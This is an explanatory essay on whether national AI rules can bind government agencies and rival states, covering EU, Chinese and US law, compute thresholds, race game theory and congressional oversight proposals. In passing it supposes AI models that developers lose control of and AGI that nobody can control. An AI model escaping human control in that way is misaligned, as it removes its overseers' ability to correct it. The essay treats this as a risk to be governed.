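# Enforcing national AI rules against government agencies and other countries, and what coordination among scientists can add

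## What it means to enforce an AI rule against a government

China has had binding rules on generative artificial intelligence (AI) services since 2023, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York have since passed laws on the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The drafters mostly had companies in mind, but government agencies also use AI, and some of them build it, including ministries, military services, intelligence services and national laboratories. If a law requires a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities but a defence laboratory can train a comparable model without testing it, part of the risk remains. Much the same happens when one country restrains its developers and a rival country does not.

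People who work on this problem disagree about the remedy. Some hold that national rules cannot bind governments at all. Others would rely on public law to bind agencies, on a verified international agreement to bind states, or on rival powers to keep each other in check. Still others want scientists to coordinate first. All of them use the word "enforcement", but its meaning depends on who is supposed to enforce what against whom.

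### Three enforcement relations

A rule can be enforced only if it applies to the actor, someone finds out about a breach, and someone is able to impose a consequence the actor would rather avoid.

A regulator that supervises a company already has more or less all of this. Under the AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2024), the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and design the system to log events automatically. National authorities use the documentation to assess compliance, and member states set the fines. A government can also put heavy pressure on a company without a dedicated AI law. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used its export control powers in June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. The department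 gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to restrict Fable 5 to US citizens, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Enforcement works differently when a government applies a rule to one of its own agencies, because both sides answer to the same president or cabinet. The rule may not apply at all, since many laws contain a national security exemption, which excludes military, defence or intelligence activity. An agency can also classify a project, and a supervisor without clearance may never hear of it. Often the only report on compliance is the agency's own. A fine on a public body largely moves money from one public account to another, so the pressure has to come from budgets, court orders, dismissals or the cancellation of a programme.

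No regulator enforces rules between states. A treaty binds only the states that choose to join it, and each party has to check for itself whether the others comply, a process known as verification. It can use inspections that the other side has agreed to, or national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, which do not require the other side's consent. Other states also have to punish a breach themselves, through sanctions, export restrictions, ending the agreement or, in the worst case, force. Steven Koonin, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that domestic oversight can make the actors within a jurisdiction transparent and accountable but cannot constrain development worldwide.

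A government's control over its agencies also matters for treaties. A state that agrees to limit military AI must ensure that its armed forces comply. If ministers cannot find out which AI systems the armed forces are training, the other parties have little reason to trust the government's assurances.

### Whom the European and Chinese rules reach

The AI Act applies to public bodies. Its definition of a "provider" includes a public authority or agency that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer", the Act's term for a professional user, can also be a public authority. A city administration that uses an AI system to sort benefit claims is therefore a deployer, just as a bank using an AI system would be.

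Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act preserves the member states' competences in national security, whatever body they entrust with the task. It also exempts AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as well as systems not on the EU market whose output is used in the Union only for those purposes. The exemption applies regardless of the type of entity involved, so a contractor working for an army is treated the same way as the army. According to *Recital 24*, the military exemption is justified because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and because defence policy is already subject to public international law.

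The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and an air force keeps its duties under the Act, because it does not sell the system exclusively for military purposes, although the air force's own use may fall outside the Act. It is also unclear where national security ends. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, traces the exclusion to the final stage of the negotiations and identifies a tension with earlier EU case law, which a future judgment could resolve by narrowing the exception. The analysis also argues that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, a counter-terrorism tool that a police force and a domestic intelligence service share would be hard to classify. The EU did not settle the matter when it revised the Act in July 2026. The European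 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changes paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13, but leaves the exemption in paragraph 3 unchanged.

For frontier AI, the less conspicuous exclusions in the same article may matter more. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model is released, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that serve only scientific research. The Act also covers providers of general-purpose models when they place a model "on the market", which it defines as supply in the course of a commercial activity. On a plain reading, an agency that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house has no duties under the Act for the training, even if the purpose is entirely civilian. Duties could arise later if the agency builds the model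 into a system and puts that system into service, which under the Act includes the agency's own use.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, approached the matter from the other end. Its Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, puts governments first. Under Article 3 each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, a party may choose between the convention's principles and "other appropriate measures". Three exclusions follow:

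- National security: a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. It may still do so, and the activities must in any case respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions.
- Research and development: the convention does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
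- National defence: it falls outside the scope altogether, without any condition.

*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption and notes that, according to the convention's explanatory report, it applies to every type of entity. "Blanket" seems too strong, because the clause lets each party choose whether to use it and attaches conditions. The word would fit the defence clause. However, the choice may make little difference in practice. An EU document on the Union's position in the convention's Conference of the Parties, reproduced by EU Monitor, treats national security activities as outside the convention. It also names the AI Act, which has its own national security exemption, as the main legal act that will implement the convention in the EU.

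China's rules have a similar effect by different means. In July 2023, several ministries and departments under the State Council, the country's executive, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China. They do not cover research and development, or business and industrial applications that do not serve the public directly. A model that a military institute trains for its own use therefore falls outside the Measures, and no special clause is needed to exempt it.

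These examples fit a wider pattern. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, compared civil AI rules in the United States, China, the EU, the United Kingdom and Singapore for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She found that the most wide-ranging frameworks exempt military uses, and that governments deal with defence AI separately from the civil debate. Cheverton writes for the defence community, and the AI company PrimerAI sponsored her paper. She warns these readers that the exemptions don't fully shield the military from civil rules. Rules on general-purpose models affect what an army can buy, and courts could apply civil liability law to military AI outside combat operations. She sees this as a problem to manage, but someone who wants agencies to be bound might see it as a partial remedy, which works only if the agency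 buys from companies the rules cover.

### The federal position in the United States

US federal policy covers agencies and companies in separate documents. The central one for agencies is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires minimum risk management practices for "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose use could significantly affect the public. An agency that cannot reduce the risk sufficiently must stop using the system. The memorandum applies to AI that agencies develop or buy, and its definition of an agency includes the military departments.

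The memorandum does not, however, cover AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System", a legal category that includes intelligence activities, the command and control of forces, and equipment that forms part of a weapon. The US Army must therefore follow the memorandum when it uses AI to handle routine personnel files, but not when it uses AI to help select targets. For national security systems, Vought refers agencies to other policies, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The memorandum also has smaller exceptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence services, which do not have to publish an AI strategy, and for AI that agencies use in basic or applied research, unless the research aims at a particular application for agency use.

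Within its scope, memorandum M-25-21 only partly meets the requirements of enforcement. It sets a rule and requires agencies to report to the budget office through compliance plans and an annual inventory of their AI uses. But the agencies write these reports themselves, and their own officials decide which risks to accept. The memorandum creates no rights for the public. It can also be withdrawn quickly, as happened to the earlier memorandum it replaced, M-24-10.

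For companies, the main federal instruments specific to AI are voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain advanced models before release. The review can last up to 30 days and focuses on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and by late June the government had published neither the procedures nor a definition of the covered models. According to Koonin, the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI. HSF Kramer doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice. Ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, which other developers will have noticed.

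President Trump and the heads of six technology companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also does not fill the gap in legislation. The administration had urged Congress in March 2026 to adopt a uniform national standard, but that summer HSF Kramer found that there was still no dedicated statute and that oversight relied on existing legal powers and informal contacts.

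A US state can regulate companies that do business there, but under the federal Constitution it cannot regulate a federal agency unless Congress consents.

The executive order and the accord cover what companies do and what the government may see of it. Neither limits the government's own use of AI. Procurement policy has moved towards fewer limits. HSF Kramer reports that the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict the use of its technology for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The government also proposed contract terms that would let agencies use any AI they buy as they see fit. Litigation over the designation was still pending at the end of June 2026. A supplier's terms of use are a weak substitute for law, but they constrain an agency from outside, and in this case the government tried to remove that constraint.

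### Agencies as developers

A strict law for companies would go some way towards covering the AI that government agencies buy, but agencies also develop their own. M-25-21 requires agencies to share their custom-developed code across the government, including models and model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make a model work), whether they developed the code or procured it. This requirement implies that agencies develop some models themselves.

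Public laboratories in both countries have worked on AI systems. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, has used its own supercomputer to work on AuroraGPT, a family of language models for science. In 2024, the US Air Force Research Laboratory introduced NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for the military's unclassified network. In China, the state-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with the company Huawei on PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters presented in 2021. None of these counts as frontier AI in 2026, and the strongest American models come from companies. The examples show that public laboratories have the staff and machines to train large models, but not whether one could reach the frontier without a company's help.

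M-25-21 may not cover laboratories of this kind. It relies on a statutory definition of an agency that leaves out facilities that the government owns and a contractor operates, "including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production activities". Contractors run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Argonne. The laboratories' work might still come under the memorandum if they develop AI "on behalf of" a covered agency, but the exceptions for research and for National Security Systems could then apply.

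### Compute, chips and data centres

Proposals to limit frontier AI usually start from computing power, because it can be counted and because it depends on physical equipment. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, expressed in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

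where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments of the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and attaches additional duties to it, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on frontier developers uses 10²⁶. A threshold is useful as a first filter because it requires no judgement about what a model can do, and a developer can work out the compute before training begins. But capability does not follow compute exactly. Better methods achieve the same performance with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a less reliable guide to capability. The AI Act therefore allows the European Commission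 to amend the threshold.

Training on this scale takes large numbers of specialised chips. Suppose one AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible figure for 2023 hardware. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for the same period. The chips have to sit close together in a data centre, a building with fast internal connections, cooling and a power supply. The supply has to be in the order of ten megawatts for 10,000 chips and a hundred megawatts for 100,000. Plans for verification rely heavily on chips, buildings and power lines because an outsider can in principle count or photograph them.

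Koonin disputes that inspectors can learn much from this equipment, because the chips are commercially available and a data centre for advertising or weather forecasting differs from one for AI training only in degree. He adds that nobody could tell from the outside whether rented machines were training a 70-billion-parameter model or forecasting the weather. His example is at the lower end of the scale, though. On the assumptions above, it stays below even the European threshold, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a far larger site. For a government's own agencies, the practical difficulty is access to records. A legislature could apply a compute threshold to a national laboratory exactly as it does to a company, but a supervisor would need the laboratory's records of chips, running times and electricity to check compliance, and an agency can classify those records.

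## The case that national rules cannot hold governments

A legislature can repeal a national security exemption and order an agency to open its records. Sceptics doubt that it will do so for frontier AI, or that such an order would last, because a government has to defend the country. They argue that advanced AI promises military advantage, and that a state that restrains itself leaves that advantage to its rivals. They also argue that outsiders can hardly detect a breach, so a rule binds only the states that are open and law-abiding.

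### From military advantage to unequal obedience

The argument is much older than today's models. Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, wanted humanity to abandon the technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, replied in *Accelerating AI* that no nation was likely to do this alone. Computing power had become essential to defence, and the US military had gone from ten Predator drones in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. He argued that if the United States gave up AI, rogue states would have a greater incentive to develop it. Shulman (2011) went further, arguing that a lead in AI might translate into overwhelming military advantage.

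McGinnis expected little from a treaty either. Building a nuclear bomb takes substantial infrastructure, whereas AI could be developed in many ways and researchers could work on it "in a garage". For the same reason, he thought a state would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents, who could earn a great deal by ignoring it. Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath not to do such research, but McGinnis replied that many governments would not let their scientists keep it. He wanted the US government to fund research on safe AI instead, through peer-reviewed grants like those in medicine.

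Frontier AI can no longer be built in a garage, because it takes large data centres to train. His point about many routes has held up better, since methods keep improving.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. They noted that a regulator of AGI has to enforce the rule at home and also get many other countries to agree to it, and that a single country's refusal might lead to catastrophe. Limits in one country might make others speed up, because the first to develop AGI could gain an immense economic and military advantage. They also reported Miller's argument that most states could violate a treaty because programmes are easy to hide, although all of them would be better off without a race.

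Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation. States had successfully brought many other technologies under international rules, and an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They also doubted that secrecy would be so easy, since cutting-edge research tends to need large investments that others might notice.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that Americans would more or less obey any limits on AI because American courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed them. It adds that China is behind in foundation models and hardware and would therefore gain from a general slowdown. Its evidence for China's intentions is China's conduct under trade agreements and precedents such as Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty. This evidence justifies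 suspicion, but it cannot show how China would treat an AI limit that was in its own interest.

Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this example.) The example shows that an inspector cannot tell what a model is for, but inspectors would not need to know that to check a limit on training compute.

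The contrast between an obedient America and a cheating China also assumes that American agencies would obey, yet the main federal memorandum on agencies' use of AI excludes National Security Systems. At present, it is plausible that companies would obey, but much less plausible that the military and the intelligence services would.

### Koonin's three constraints

Koonin's Hoover Institution paper makes the sceptical case more systematically. He does not object to rules on how people use AI within a country, but he has doubts about limiting its development worldwide, which he bases on three structural constraints.

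In Koonin's view, AI development offers no means of verification equivalent to those for nuclear and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons programmes need enrichment plants and reactors, which satellites and air samples can reveal. Biological weapons programmes are harder to find, but a supplier of synthetic DNA can flag a dangerous sequence, and a state that vaccinates its population before an attack leaves traces. How far Koonin's view holds for very large training runs is a technical question about chips, electricity and intelligence gathering.

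Koonin's second constraint is self-interest. States signed the climate agreements of Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, but some later withdrew, revised their targets or let emissions rise. Koonin expects AI agreements to fare worse, because a state that breaks one gains military power as well as money, and the temptation grows as AI becomes more decisive in war. He expects democracies to comply visibly and authoritarian states to comply only if they choose to. But his own examples are less bleak than his conclusion. He grants that non-proliferation efforts slowed the spread of nuclear weapons where the United States and its allies kept up pressure. Slowing a technology may be very valuable when people are still trying to understand its risks.

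The third constraint is that oncologists, farmers and teachers would all lose something if AI stopped improving, whereas few voters feel a loss when their country does not build nuclear weapons. Koonin doubts that any government could resist pressure from the people who benefit from AI for long. This seems right for a general halt, but the argument is weaker against a narrower rule. A limit on new frontier training leaves existing tools in place, and a rule that makes a defence laboratory test its models takes nothing away from an oncologist.

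Koonin's programme reflects the distinction. He wants laboratories in the United States to document capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents for a designated government body. He also wants stronger defences, public funding for research into how models work internally, and continued American leadership at the frontier. Internationally, he would pursue only narrow agreements, for example against weapons that kill without a human properly in charge, against using AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and against using it to attack the systems through which states command their nuclear forces. Although his domestic duties fall on laboratories, these agreements largely concern what militaries do, so he accepts that states might bind their own forces where civilians would lose little.

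Other scholars at Hoover draw a different conclusion from similar worries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. According to Koonin's summary, Ferguson thinks the danger is serious enough to justify a rapid US-China détente based on AI arms control.

### Two states and a shared loss

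Game theory helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it A's "dominant" strategy, and the same is true for B. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A national law does not solve it, because the government gains from racing and would have to enforce the law against its own agencies.

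The table leaves out any danger from the race itself. Suppose now that racing by either state creates a risk of disaster that costs both of them 1.5 on average:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Restraint has become the best reply to restraint, since 3 is more than 2.5. But racing remains the best reply to racing, since 0.5 is more than −0.5. The game has two stable outcomes, and each state wants to hold back if it can be confident that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint pays for A when

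3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must exceed two thirds. With a shared loss of *L* in place of 1.5, the condition becomes *p* > 1/*L*. A state that expects a loss of 3 needs only one chance in three that its rival will hold back. A state that expects a loss below 1 will race whatever it believes about the other.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, has the second structure, which they call a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. War could add to the loss, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into one. Nobody has measured *L*, however, and governments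 act on their own estimates of it, so an official who considers the danger remote is still playing the first game.

Even governments that agree about the danger may fail to stop if they cannot observe each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms rather than governments. In its model, when the risk of disaster is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can monitor each other only imperfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the others give up first.

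### Trading safety for speed

Developers usually have to decide how much testing to skip, not simply whether to race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

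A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival to success is worth *se*. But it also adds a risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

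ε · *se*/μ = ε/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ/(*en*).

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams settle on *s* = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the probability is 80%.

More information increases the danger in these two cases, to about 67% and 83% if each team learns its own capability. Making all capabilities public does not change these figures at these values of μ and *e*. A leader who can see a close competitor keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is then less likely to win.

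This is weaker evidence against inspections, which reveal what a rival can do, than it first appears, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements or respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium, but note that secrecy can hinder the trust this requires.

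They do not consider a national law that binds only one team, but their assumptions allow us to work out an example. Suppose two teams do not know their capabilities, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 as before. A law holds one of them to complete safety, and the other knows it. The second team now maximises *s*(1 − *s*²/2) and chooses a safety level of about 0.82, because it no longer has to skimp as much on safety to stay ahead. The restrained team's chance of winning drops from one half to one third, as sceptics would predict. But the probability of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and even the restrained team's expected payoff rises, from 0.25 to 0.33. Unilateral restraint therefore helps in this model, though a different model could give a different answer. The result also depends on the rival believing that the law works. If it suspects that a secret agency is still racing while the company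 is restrained, it has no reason to ease off.

### Displacement into secret agencies

Some sceptics fear that strict rules on companies would push frontier AI work into a secret government project. They argue that the rules would make this work slower or impossible in the private sector, while the government would still want military AI. An exempt agency could then hire the researchers, acquire the chips and classify the results, leaving the public with the same technology but less knowledge of it.

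The online essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* makes part of this argument. It predicts that the US military would at some point confiscate a leading private project, if the military was not already ahead in secret. Private developers might escape by staying underground or moving to a "safe haven" country. Koonin has a related worry that AI laboratories would be harder to supervise than banks. Banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas a laboratory could relocate or publish its models. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that a government has more power over a laboratory than he assumes.

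In the essay, the military takes over because AI matters to national security, a motive it would have even if companies faced no rules. Strict rules could strengthen that motive by leaving an agency with no frontier model to buy. They could also slow the agency down, since the strongest American models come from companies. Binding American rules on frontier companies have so far been too light to show which effect is larger. In either case, the shift from companies to an agency depends on the agency being exempt from the rules, so it is at least as much a reason to include agencies in the law as to spare companies.

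### Whether deregulation buys security

Many politicians conclude that a country should drop its own safety rules to stay ahead, which goes further than the sceptics' argument supports. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He asks whether deregulation delivers the security its supporters promise, leaving aside whether cooperation would be better. It would do so only if it produced a lasting lead, rules slowed innovation substantially, and the extra speed was worth more than the protection lost.

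Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These are test results up to early 2025, and a benchmark gap is a poor measure of a military lead. But if leads are this short, the payoff of 4 for racing alone is too high. Once that payoff falls below 3, restraint is the best reply to restraint, even without any shared loss.

His evidence that rules impose little burden is weaker. In a pilot of a US risk management framework, 67% of participants said it streamlined their processes, and a study of supervised trial schemes for financial technology found a 15% increase in funding. These measures help companies manage risk or try out products, whereas a compute limit would forbid some training runs. Their success is therefore little evidence of how burdensome such a limit would be.

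Abiri argues that deregulation damages security at every stage. In the near term, a country loses disclosure duties and liability rules that help against cyberattacks and disinformation. Later, it loses checks on models and DNA orders that make biological weapons harder to build. In the long run, it may deploy AGI that nobody can control. These are forecasts, but they identify harms that a country can suffer from its own systems, whatever its rivals do. Koonin would keep some domestic oversight for a similar reason, but he disagrees with Abiri about the value of being first. He makes American leadership at the frontier a policy goal, while Abiri expects rivals to catch up within months.

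## The case for binding a government's own agencies by law

Some lawyers answer the sceptics by proposing that the law explicitly cover government agencies and give a body outside the executive, such as a legislature, an auditor or a court, the power to stop them. They then have to explain why an executive that commands the army and the police would obey a body with no forces of its own.

### A law with no enforcer above the state

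Critics of international law have long complained that nobody stands above states to enforce it. In *Law for States*, the Harvard law professors Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue that constitutional law has the same defect, because courts are part of the government and control neither its money nor its troops. James Madison, a main drafter of the US Constitution, called written limits on government "parchment barriers" that majorities had repeatedly broken.

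A statute governing the AI that agencies build would be what Goldsmith and Levinson call an intermediate case. Nobody doubts where a statute comes from, and the legislature can amend it when it proves unclear, but no authority above the state can enforce it.

Governments nevertheless follow many rules they find inconvenient. Popular US presidents leave office after their second term, and populous US states accept having no more senators than small ones. Goldsmith and Levinson collect several explanations. A party in power may respect its opponents' rights because it expects to be in opposition one day. Politicians may accept a ruling they dislike because they value a working constitution more than the point at issue, and a court helps them by making clear who has broken the rules. Officials may also come to see a rule as legitimate, especially if they think the procedure behind it was fair.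 Madison relied on rivalry between the branches of government, each of which would defend its own powers.

A simple calculation shows when reciprocity between two parties is enough. Suppose the party in office gains *G* per term by ignoring a limit on government AI, for example by using AI to investigate its opponents. It loses *H* in any term in which the other party does the same to it. Once one party breaks the rule, both ignore it from then on. The party expects to be out of office with probability *q* in each later term, and it values each term at δ times the one before. It keeps the rule if

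*H*/*G* > 1/(δ*q*) − 1.

If δ = 0.8 and the government has an even chance of being out of office, *H* must be more than 1.5 times *G*. If that chance drops to one in four, *H* must be more than 4 times *G*. A government that expects AI to keep it in power therefore has much less reason to obey, which is an argument for setting the limits early.

Goldsmith and Levinson take no position on how well any of this works. They suspect that much apparent obedience is coincidence, because many constitutional rules forbid things that powerful people did not much want to do anyway. They also note that the US Supreme Court is cautious where elected politicians have intense preferences, as in foreign affairs. Military AI is likely to be such an area, so public law on it probably needs more than a general prohibition and court review after the fact.

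### Approval before deployment

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes giving the US Congress a direct say over such deployments. He starts from the fact that government staff help restrain a president. Soldiers and civil servants have a duty to uphold the Constitution, and the threat of prosecution gives them reason to resist abuses. But a government could build AI systems that obey every instruction, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The Senate already confirms the heads of departments, and O'Keefe argues that once AI does most of a department's work, the design of the system matters at least as much as who runs the department.

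His procedure has four steps:

1. Congress designates "Protected Use Cases", areas of government in which AI would be especially open to abuse. O'Keefe's candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. A statute prohibits the use of AI in these areas by default.
3. The president submits a proposal for a particular system, with its models, safeguards, test results, authorised users and permitted uses.
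4. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on an ordinary bill that permits this deployment and no other.

Congress could add an expiry date or reporting duties to an approval, and it could specify that breaching any safeguard voids the approval. Federal employees who wilfully deployed a system without approval would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who wilfully helped them. O'Keefe also wants Congress to have its own AI office, with technical experts, security clearances and secure computers, so that members do not depend on the executive's account of a system.

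Under this procedure, Congress would not have to foresee every design choice, because members would judge one system at a time, much as senators judge a nominee. The initial ban is the politically difficult part, since a president would have to sign it or two thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto.

The proposal also has a large gap for frontier AI. O'Keefe would have Congress approve testing and development in advance, because an agency cannot propose a system it was never allowed to build. Training alone would therefore not trigger a vote, however much compute it took. This makes sense if the main danger is repression at home, O'Keefe's chief concern. But a model that a foreign service could steal, or that its developers could lose control of, is dangerous before anyone deploys it.

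### Money, auditors and courts

Congress can also withhold money from agencies. Under the Constitution, the executive may spend only what Congress has appropriated, and O'Keefe notes that early Congresses fixed even the number of troops and their daily rations. Congressional committees see budget requests, including classified ones, and can cut a programme, attach conditions or forbid spending on a particular purpose. They can do this before an agency acts and without going to court. However, a budget shows only categories of spending, so a line for computing services does not show what the computers are used for.

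Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can read internal records, demand documents and interview staff. When they find a problem, they can only recommend changes or refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. The president can dismiss them. The secretary of defense can also stop an inquiry by the department's inspector general to protect national security, but the inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, is independent of the president and can go to court for records that an agency withholds, unless they concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. It too reports its findings and recommends changes, and it relies on Congress to act on them.

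Judges can issue binding orders, but only if someone brings a case. O'Keefe's article opens with the example of a preliminary injunction that Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic on 26 March 2026 in its dispute with the Defense Department over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic knew about the designation and could show that it suffered harm, whereas a citizen who suspects a secret training run usually can't show that the run exists or that it harmed them.

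Cleared courts, whose judges may see secret evidence, reduce this problem. *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, a 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a French example. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance by the intelligence services can apply to a specialist panel of the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. The panel examines information that the applicant never sees, can raise violations of the law on its own initiative, and can order the authorities to remedy them. This description comes from the Council of State itself, so its view that the panel is effective is not independent. For a similar AI panel, the law would need to require agencies to apply before a large training run, since few outsiders would know when to complain.

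### Staff and personal liability

Employees often know more than any supervisor. Engineers know how long a training run lasted, and procurement officers know how many chips the agency rented. US law gives intelligence staff a protected way to report serious concerns about classified activities. An employee goes to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress. The employee cannot impose consequences, but a complaint can lead to a budget cut or a criminal inquiry. One weakness is that the complaint goes through the agency it is about. Staff must also know that a rule exists and trust the agency not to ruin their careers.

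A public body pays fines with public money. Personal liability addresses this weakness, because an official cannot pass prison or dismissal on to the taxpayer. O'Keefe models his penalties partly on the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits federal employees from spending more than Congress has appropriated. Prosecutors have apparently never won a conviction under that act, so the precedent is less encouraging than it looks. Penalties for vendors may deter more, because a company's shareholders and lawyers would ask to see the approval before the company signed a contract.

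### Fines and national security claims in Europe

The EU AI Act provides for fines on public bodies. According to the law firm CMS's *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties, delegation of power and committee procedure* (2024), companies that engage in prohibited AI practices risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3%. But Article 99(8), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets each member state decide how far authorities may fine its public bodies. That provision sets no minimum, so a government can presumably keep the fines for its ministries very low.

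Article 100 directly caps fines for the EU's own institutions and agencies. According to CMS, the caps are €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches, a twentieth or less of the fixed amounts for companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, can impose these fines. The money goes into the EU's general budget, so the institutions as a group lose nothing.

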